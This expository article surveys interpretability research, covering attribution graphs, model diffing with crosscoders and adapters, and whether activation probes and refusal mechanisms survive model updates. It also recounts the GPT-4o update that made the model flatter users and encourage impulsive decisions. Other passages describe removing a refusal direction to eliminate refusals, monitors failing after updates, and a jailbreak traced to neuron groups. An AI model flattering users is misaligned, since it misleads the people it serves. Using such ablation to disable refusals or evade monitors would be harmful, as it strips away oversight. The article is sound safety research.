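Finally, a person sorts related features into groups. For the Dallas prompt, the Texas group included a feature for law and government in Texas, because the feature's legal side made no difference to this answer. The grouped graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

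### Testing the explanation in the real model

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed a group of features by setting each one to a negative multiple of its original value. They had labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
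| Suppress "Dallas" | Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened and Texas features hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gave answers that were not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland. This swap is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to answer "Sacramento". It doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer. Some swaps also needed a stronger intervention, especially when the new features did not represent a US state.

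Other tests have given less clear results. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the idea of separate paths but doesn't fully explain the arithmetic.

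### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Even in the successful cases, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained person usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, and validation could take longer. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that even prompts of tens of words take a few hours of work.

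The unexplained share of the influence grows with each step in a path. If 80% of each node's input comes from known features, a two-step explanation covers 64% of the influence (0.8 × 0.8) and a three-step one covers 51%. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' sample graphs, the completeness score was 0.80, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt.

Error terms can also hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a misspelled request with scrambled capitals for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this. This is a serious weakness for incident investigations, because unusual inputs are often the ones that need explaining.

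The original graphs also did not explain why the model attended to particular words. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traced this answer to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model had drawn on that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question and left out the step that identified 1945 as correct.

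Inactive features can matter too. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone it has little information about, a researcher must find out why those features were off. The graph contains only active features, so researchers need either a hypothesis about what is missing or a second prompt for comparison. For example, they can compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional "Michael Batkin".

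### Progress on attention

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap. An attention layer contains many attention heads, each of which calculates how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier one. The calculation multiplies numbers from the two tokens. If the current token's numbers are the sum of features a and b, and the earlier token's are the sum of c and d, then

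(a + b) × (c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd

so researchers can see which pair of features contributed most. The real calculation uses lists of numbers and a table of weights, but it splits up in the same way.

For the Sally prompt, a feature on "Sally" representing the name of an aunt or uncle made an important contribution. When the researchers removed this feature from the calculation in a selected 3–10% of heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that responded to a "correct answer" feature on the option with 1945.

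This version of the method uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so links through MLP layers are no longer simply activation times weight. It also can't automatically find why a head didn't attend to other tokens, even though tokens compete for its attention. Work on attention has continued. For example, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for splitting attention calculations into readable parts, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tool for viewing attention heads.

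### Replication and automated reading

Other groups have rebuilt the method independently. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, introducing a joint review by researchers from five organisations, report public versions from the Anthropic Fellows programme and the research group EleutherAI, and an internal one at the company Goodfire. By the time of the review, people had made over 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. The replications reproduced many of the original findings, but mostly on small models, and with some parts that nobody could interpret.

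The quality of the replacement varies with the model and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original in 98.7% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 50%, because the study used its own prompts for a particular task.

The clearest improvement since 2025 is in automating the human work of sorting features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features based on their descriptions. They tested this on graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's strength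 made the answer more likely. Labelling cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

Patel and colleagues also used the method to search for mechanisms nobody had suspected. They labelled 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, had another language model choose ten for people to read, and found two of interest. In one, the text "the highway begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers before the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". But on arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

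*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the process on Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. The program groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the input and affect the output in similar ways. A language model then writes a label for each group, and a second one uses the label to predict the group's behaviour. Predictions of the groups' effects on the output had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real values when a model had written the labels, and 0.65 when people had. The two kinds of label did about equally well at predicting responses to the input. Arora and colleagues also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that got the model to give harmful medical advice.

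Their success raises the question of whether transcoders are worth the trouble. Arora and colleagues cite their earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for the finding that explanations built from neurons can be about as compact as those built from SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on their measures, but they selected neurons more crudely, by ignoring weak activations. Using the original neurons avoids the errors of an imperfect replacement, although their mixed meanings remain a problem.

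### Can a convincing graph be wrong?

A replacement model can produce the right output by different steps from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a tiny network whose steps the researchers programmed by hand. The network has four yes/no inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. With a strong enough penalty on active features, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any features in its second layer. It had learned a separate feature for each of the four input combinations that give 1, so a graph based on it would show a lookup table instead of a two-step calculation.

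The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because an early feature that is already active can contribute to later layers while adding little to the penalty. The researchers' post reports similar signs in real models. In graphs from Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, whereas with ordinary transcoders they were spread evenly across layers. The researchers call this indirect evidence, since nobody knows the true steps in those models. This fault hides intermediate steps, so it would make a model seem to rely on memorisation more than it does. It is therefore a poor explanation for the Texas step, which appeared in the graph.

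One reader of the post replied that unfaithful graphs matter only if they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers answered that two programs can multiply any two numbers correctly by different methods. The reader's standard may be enough for someone who only wants to predict a system's behaviour, but an auditor tracing a particular decision needs to know which method the system used.

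Intervening in the original model is the main way to check whether a graph is faithful to it, and the evidence from these interventions is stronger for short links than for long chains. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change to the replacement model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

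Labels can also be wrong when the graph is right. Arithmetic features should be the easiest to label, because researchers can check each one on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. But Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusals, where no complete list of cases exists.

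Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether SAEs find real features at all. In artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real models, the paper compares trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were partly random.

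| Test | Trained SAEs | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a property of a text from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The last row is a particular problem for circuit tracing, which relies on editing features to confirm its explanations. A successful edit on its own is weak evidence that a feature's label is correct. The Dallas experiment is harder to dismiss because its graph also predicted which other groups would change and which would stay the same.

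In their review, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath partly defend SAEs and related methods. Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for can train a simple detector for it, called a linear probe. SAEs and attribution graphs can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the line began, and changing those features changed how the line ended. This justifies using these methods to generate hypotheses, provided someone tests them afterwards.

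### From one token to a deployed system

An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review compares it to an execution trace, because it can show how the model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. If the lender's assistant writes a 300-token refusal letter, a full account would require 300 graphs, which would take 300 to 600 hours to read by hand. Automatic labelling would cost $15 to $180 at Patel and colleagues' prices, and people would still have to check the results.

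An investigator could trace just the word "refuse", but the model may have decided to refuse much earlier, in a long passage of written reasoning. Tracing every decision of a busy service is far from practical. Even if each of the 400 million daily requests to Cursor's Tab had needed only one graph, labelling the graphs at 5 cents each would have cost $20 million a day.

Finding no faults in a model is weak evidence that it has none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and tracing would find it a quarter of the time. If tracing finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so a clean result should count for little in a safety case.

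Updates add another difficulty, because researchers train a transcoder on one version of a model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on a single H100 chip takes about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. With 48 chips, as many as Gensyn used to train OPEN-1B, training the transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter model would take at least 80 hours. A model updated every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, would have gone through 16 versions by then. The transcoder would be out of date before anyone could use it, unless it also worked on later versions.

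## Can interpretability show what an update changed?

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what an update changed. An engineer who knows how the old version behaves may not need a complete explanation of the new one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare diffing to version control, which lets programmers review the changed lines without rereading the whole program. A diff can in principle reveal a change that nobody expected, whereas a regression test covers only what its author thought to test.

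In the lender example, subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows what the update changed. B's default lowered the income weight by 0.48 and the debt weight by 0.16, so A's score fell by 2 × 0.48 + 1 × 0.16 = 1.12. Subtracting the weights of two large models would give billions of numbers that nobody can read, so researchers compare the models' activations, features or computations instead.

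The change an update makes to a model should be easier to understand than the whole model because most of the model stays the same. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller dataset) mostly adjusted abilities the model already had.

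### Subtracting activations

The simplest method is to run both versions on the same text and subtract the old activations from the new ones. For example, the two units represented Texas as (1, 0), rhyme as (−0.5, 0.87) and debt as (−0.5, −0.87).

| Text | Old activations | New activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.60, −0.30) | (−0.30, −0.40) |
| A football report | (−0.40, 0.80) | (−0.60, 0.33) | (−0.20, −0.47) |
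| Average | | | (−0.25, −0.435) |

The average difference is half the debt direction. Neither text is about debt, so the update seems to have pushed the model towards that subject whatever the input.

Minder and colleagues call their version of this method the Activation Difference Lens. They average the differences in the model's middle layer over 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens, and interpret the averages in two main ways. Patchscope inserts an average into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records which tokens the model produces. Steering adds a multiple of an average to the new model's activations while it writes. When they steered a model that had learned to give risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

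They tested the method on 33 models, made from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained each one for a single narrow purpose, such as stating false facts about baking, giving harmful advice or hiding a secret word in a guessing game. One model had come to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers. A language model acting as an interpretability agent was given the Patchscope tokens and steered answers, and had to work out what the training was for.

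With up to five prompts to both versions, the interpretability agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. A black-box agent did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents had more trouble with details. The interpretability agent earned one of the top two grades on a five-grade scale for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the black-box agent.

The traces were so clear partly because all the examples in each training set had something in common. If every document is about baking, a model can predict them better by always favouring baking words. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues restored the old activations along the direction of the difference between old and new. The models then did worse on their training documents, and two of the three did better on unrelated web text.

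Mixing in other data weakened the traces considerably. Even adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Some models, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, so the traces may have weakened partly because the models had changed less. Training on fewer documents also left weaker traces, which is a concern for systems that learn in many small steps.

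### Crosscoders

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two versions of a model. It describes both with one list of features, but each feature has two decoder vectors, one for what it adds to the old model's activations and one for what it adds to the new model's. For one token, the crosscoder computes

z = the strongest entries of ½ × (E_old × x_old + E_new × x_new)

where x_old and x_new are the two versions' activations, E_old and E_new are tables of learned weights called encoders, and z is the list of feature strengths. The decoders, D_old and D_new, then try to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the total error:

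loss = ‖x_old − D_old × z‖² + ‖x_new − D_new × z‖²

A feature that matters in only one version needs a large decoder vector only there. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

R = length in the new version / (length in the old version + length in the new version)

| Feature | Old vector | New vector | R | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.5 | Shared |
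| Debt | (0.3, 0.4) | (3, 4) | 0.91 | New, or much stronger |
| Rhyme | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | Lost |
| Refusal | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0.5 | Shared, although it has turned by 90° |

The last row shows that R misses a change of direction, so researchers also have to compare the vectors themselves.

### False differences and missed ones

The original crosscoders were trained with a penalty meant to keep explanations short. For each active feature, the penalty adds the feature's strength times the combined length of its two vectors to the loss. There are two ways this penalty can make shared features look new.

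In shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature's weaker vector. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 should have a vector of length 0.3 in the old version and 2 in the new one. For a true length a, training chooses the length d that minimises (a − d)² + λd, where λ is the size of the penalty. This gives d = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.6, the lengths become 0 and 1.7, so R is 1 and the feature looks entirely new, although the true value of R is 2/2.3, or about 0.87.

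In decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two, one for each version. A shared feature with a length of 1 in both versions adds 2 to the penalty, and two separate features with a length of 1 each add the same total. The penalty therefore does not discourage the split.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), an earlier paper by Minder, Dumas and others, replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. This rule keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and does not penalize a vector's length, so the weak vector can stay at 0.3. Two separate features also take up two of that fixed number when one would be enough.

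BatchTopK leaves the opposite problem, which is that crosscoders overlook real changes. Most text uses features that both versions share, so those features reduce the loss most and take most of the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by reserving 80% of the features for differences and adding another term to the loss:

‖(x_new − x_old) − (D_new − D_old) × z_reserved‖²

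The reserved features now have to predict how the activations changed. The researchers also included each version's answers to the same kinds of general prompts to make the changes more visible.

They tested the method on ten narrowly trained models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they took the three reserved features with the highest R, read the texts that most activated each feature, and used the features for steering. The method found a feature connected to the trained behaviour in all ten models, while older crosscoders found one in six at most. In the baking case, strengthening the feature in the original model led it to produce text endorsing the false claim that professionals preheat the oven to 450°F. These features gave an automated grader about as much information as activation differences did, except for the model that preferred cats, where activation differences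 were more informative.

Kassem and colleagues report no false positives at the level of whole methods, but they use "false positive" for cases where a method finds nothing, which are misses. Usually only the top one of the three candidate features for each model had a systematic effect, so an engineer would still have to discard the other two. The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every reserved feature. This check is useful but easy to pass, because identical copies have no harmless differences that could cause a false alarm.

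Comparing models is harder when a company switches to another supplier's model, because the two may have different numbers of layers and units and split text into different tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder has separate sections for features of model A, features of model B and shared features. A feature in the A section cannot contribute to B's activations. In artificial data with known answers, this design found more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, but it usually produced more false ones too.

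Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the method found a Qwen feature for following the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. It also found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not been looking for. But most of the features it identified as exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In three runs with different random seeds, the Chinese Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. The method also had difficulty isolating features in early trials on a model and its fine-tuned version, so it may be less suitable for ordinary updates than for a change of supplier.

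### Modelling the change in computation

Like SAEs, crosscoders don't show how a model computes its activations. A transcoder adapter, introduced by Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, models the change in an MLP layer's computation directly:

new MLP(x) ≈ old MLP(x) + adapter(x)

The researchers keep the old layer and train a small transcoder, the adapter, beside it to supply what is missing. For the lender, the adapter would be −0.48 × income − 0.16 × debt. Every feature in an adapter belongs to the update by design, so nobody has to sort new features from shared ones afterwards.

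Hu and colleagues tried this on two pairs of models, each an older model and a version trained to reason at length. The adapters needed 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders that replace a whole layer. This is good evidence that a change can be simpler to describe than a model.

For the smaller pair, with 7 billion parameters, they measured how often each substitute predicted a different next token from the new model.

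| Substitute for the new model | Different next token |
|---|---|
| The old model | 39.2% |
| The new model with the old MLP layers | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| The same, with the densest adapter | 9.2% |

Sorting an adapter's features gives an overview of the update. For one adapter, a language model judged about 48% of the features to be ordinary language features, such as ones for punctuation, 37% to concern mathematics, science or code, and only 9% to be directly related to reasoning habits. Removing the reasoning features mainly shortened the answers, while removing the others had a larger effect on accuracy relative to length.

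One of those habits is hesitation. On a competition problem, the new model correctly concluded that the answer was 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait". An attribution graph traced this to features that promote hesitation words and features that respond to the prompt's formatting. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no adapter feature that checked the result. The update therefore seems to have added hesitation without a check, although the old layers may do some checking.

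The researchers tested this explanation by removing the two kinds of features, 2.5% of the total, from the adapter. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, and the answers became less than half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Suppressing these features in the real model also shortened its answers, but accuracy fell somewhat more.

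Adapters do not explain changes in attention, because the substitute model has the same attention layers as the new model. Those layers alone did not produce the long answers, but they may contribute to other changes.

### How far the results apply to ordinary updates

Most successful diffs so far have detected narrow changes that researchers made on purpose, which shows that the methods can find one strong, consistent change. A normal release combines many kinds of training data. When Minder and colleagues examined broad chat training, they found few or no readable traces in the activation differences. Finding no traces in a normal release would therefore be weak evidence that nothing important had changed.

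But some real updates are narrow. If the lender fine-tuned its assistant only on refusal letters, the training would resemble these experiments. Training on a more specific subject, such as medical images, left traces that were weaker but still partly readable. A narrow change made after broad training can also be detected. When Minder and colleagues compared narrowly trained chat models with the models from before chat training, their agent still identified the false facts about as well.

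The reasoning models are the best evidence about broad updates, since one of them had trained on 800,000 varied examples. The diff was informative, but the adapter for the smaller pair had about 229,000 features, most of them with no obvious connection to the new model's distinctive behaviour. Hu and colleagues could explain hesitation because they knew which words to look for. A developer who didn't already suspect something would have to rely on automatic labels to choose which features to investigate, and could miss a dangerous change.

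### Do monitors still work after an update?

Developers also use activations to monitor deployed models. A linear probe, for example, can flag harmful requests by computing a weighted sum of a layer's activations and comparing it with a threshold. If an update changes how the model represents harmful requests, the probe may stop working.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models and applied them unchanged to updated versions, testing 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases for any type of quantization. Low-rank adaptation lowered it by that much in about 43% of cases, and in 54% when combined with quantization.

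The share of probes with such a drop also varied by subject, from 57% for private information to 36% for harmful requests and 8% for whether the model should refuse. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models usually still represented the information, but in a different direction.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much less decay. Probes that detect harmful requests, trained on four original models, worked about as well on those models' chat versions and on versions trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. On prompts from the same source as the training set, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°.

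Geometry explains why a probe can still work after a turn of this size. Suppose harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first number. If the harmful average turns by 30°, it becomes (1.73, 1), which leaves the probe with 87% of the original separation. The reasoning models did slightly better than this calculation predicts.

The old threshold may stop working even if the AUC is stable. If the update also adds 1.2 to the first number for every request, the scores stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. But a probe with a threshold of 1 would now flag the average harmless request. Tsatsos saw this kind of problem with harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The probes flagged 29–42% of them on the original models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

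The two studies largely agree where they overlap. Duan's most stable probe used the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos's. The studies also read different parts of the input, with Duan using the last token of a chat-formatted prompt and Tsatsos averaging the last eight tokens of plain text. *Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that this difference can matter. Its probes carried over well to later versions when they read a text itself, but only partly when they read the position where the model forms its answer.

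A series of small updates can gradually make a probe less accurate. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model during reinforcement learning on code, using a probe to identify which task the prompt had assigned to a particular name. The original probe's accuracy fell at every checkpoint they sampled, from 86.4% to 71.4%, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint ended at 79.2%. Other training runs may affect probes less. In a preliminary test by Tsatsos, the reinforcement-learning checkpoints had almost the same activations as the original models. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) also found that probes for predicting a model's success on tasks could keep working through much of its initial training, with an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint.

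Repairing a probe can take little labelled data. Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without any labelled examples, and this fixed all 111 cases in a targeted test. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) studied transferring probes between different models using unlabelled text, and found that very simple probes based on the shift between two averages worked best. A developer still needs some labelled examples to confirm that a repair worked and to set the threshold.

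### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Larger sets of features sometimes survive an update too. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test in which an SAE trained on the original Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, while an SAE trained on the chat version itself preserved 99.01%. The same approach worked poorly for Gemma v1 2B. In a 2026 study that Tsatsos also cites, old features remained relevant after chat training but became active on different texts. An engineer who reuses an old SAE therefore has to check its labels as well as its reconstruction error.

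Training a new SAE for every checkpoint makes it hard to match features between checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds learn partly different features. If a refusal feature is missing from the new SAE, the update may have removed it from the model, or the new SAE may have divided it up differently.

A crosscoder with one decoder per checkpoint avoids the matching, because each feature keeps its place in the list while its vectors change. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used this approach to study when language features emerge during initial training, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) used it to study how models forget earlier tasks. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* warns that the features only approximate what the network has learned. A crosscoder also covers only the checkpoints used to train it, so, like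 a transcoder, it soon goes out of date if releases are frequent.

### Checking that refusal survives

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a more focused use of these methods, in which a program checks after each update whether the mechanism behind a safety behaviour is still intact. If researchers knew the 50 features that implement refusal, for instance, the program could inspect those features instead of trying huge numbers of prompts. It might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. The Initiative acknowledges that mature tools for this do not yet exist.

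Researchers already have a simple candidate for part of such a mechanism: the refusal direction, which is a model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Cosine similarity measures how far this direction has turned, with 1 meaning no turn and 0 a right angle. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction drifted steadily during ordinary instruction training in three models, fastest at the start. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes also measuring how strongly harmful requests still activate the original refusal structure.

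Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such measurements track safety. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In some runs they added 500 safety prompts, and the models learned from example answers to these prompts, the original model's output scores, or both. They averaged the results over three task orders.

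| Model | Training | Similarity to original refusal direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 1.000 | 52.1% |
| Mistral | Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Mistral | Tasks and example answers | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| Mistral | Tasks and original scores | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| Mistral | Tasks and both | 0.960 | 7.1% |
| Llama | None | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Llama | Tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% |
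| Llama | Tasks and example answers | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Llama | Tasks and original scores | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Llama | Tasks and both | 0.992 | 1.4% |

For Mistral, an alarm set at a similarity of 0.8 would go off both for the version that answered the most harmful requests and for the one that answered the fewest. Behaviour can also change when similarity stays high. The Mistral version trained with both safety signals kept a similarity of 0.960, but it answered far fewer harmful requests than the original and refused 60.5% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 13.0%.

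Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also removed each version's own refusal direction from its activations. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama and 65% in the version trained on the tasks alone, so the direction remained about as important to the refusals that were left. Yet the trained version answered more than six times as many harmful requests as the original. A check that used this measurement to see whether the direction had survived would have missed the damage, which makes it less likely that such a check could give early warning.

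In the Llama version trained with example answers, removing the direction eliminated only 6% of refusals. The model was refusing almost every harmful request but no longer depended much on that direction to do so. A check on the old mechanism would have indicated a failure, even though the model had become less willing to help with harm.

These experiments used one direction in one layer of fairly small models, and refusal may involve several directions. Checking many features and their connections to the output could work better, but the check would also have to show that the model still uses those features. In one of Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51% during training while a probe's accuracy showed no clear trend, so information can remain readable inside a model that increasingly fails to use it.

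For now, a survival check is more useful for deciding when to run behavioural tests than for replacing them. The check takes little computation, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado calculated each refusal direction from only 224 prompts. Developers would need to repeat both kinds of test even when they reuse the same training data, because the effect can depend on earlier updates. After training on the science questions, Llama answered 10.4% of harmful requests when those questions came first and an average of 47.7% when they came last.

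## How well have developers explained real changes and failures?

Researchers who test model diffing usually know what changed because they made the change themselves, but developers investigating a real failure may have only complaints to start from. Four detailed accounts from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far developers get. Developers attributed the problem to training in two cases and to the servers that ran the models in a third. In the fourth, the developer and outside investigators had to reconstruct what more than a thousand agents had done.

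### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It edited the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

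OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the changes in a model update. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how memory and newer data were used, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

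Changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and two changes each shift the difference by 0.2 points towards the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores 0.1 points higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher with both.

The combined version did well in OpenAI's automated tests. The small group of users who tried it before the full release also seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because one of the measures was the thumbs-up rating, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not asked them to check. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good scores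 more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account on 2 May. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the effect. Memory seemed to make flattery worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

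Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it is good evidence that the update was responsible but doesn't separate the effects of each change. To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have had to train and compare up to eight versions, one for each combination. It published no such comparison, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### The habit that came from a reward for nerdiness

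A year later, OpenAI traced a more trivial habit much further. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to use so many goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in the check. The use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

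The words became more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked again, this time counting them separately for each personality users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. A general internet trend would probably have spread more evenly across personalities.

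The standing instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference without any fault in training. OpenAI therefore took outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for being nerdy tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words.

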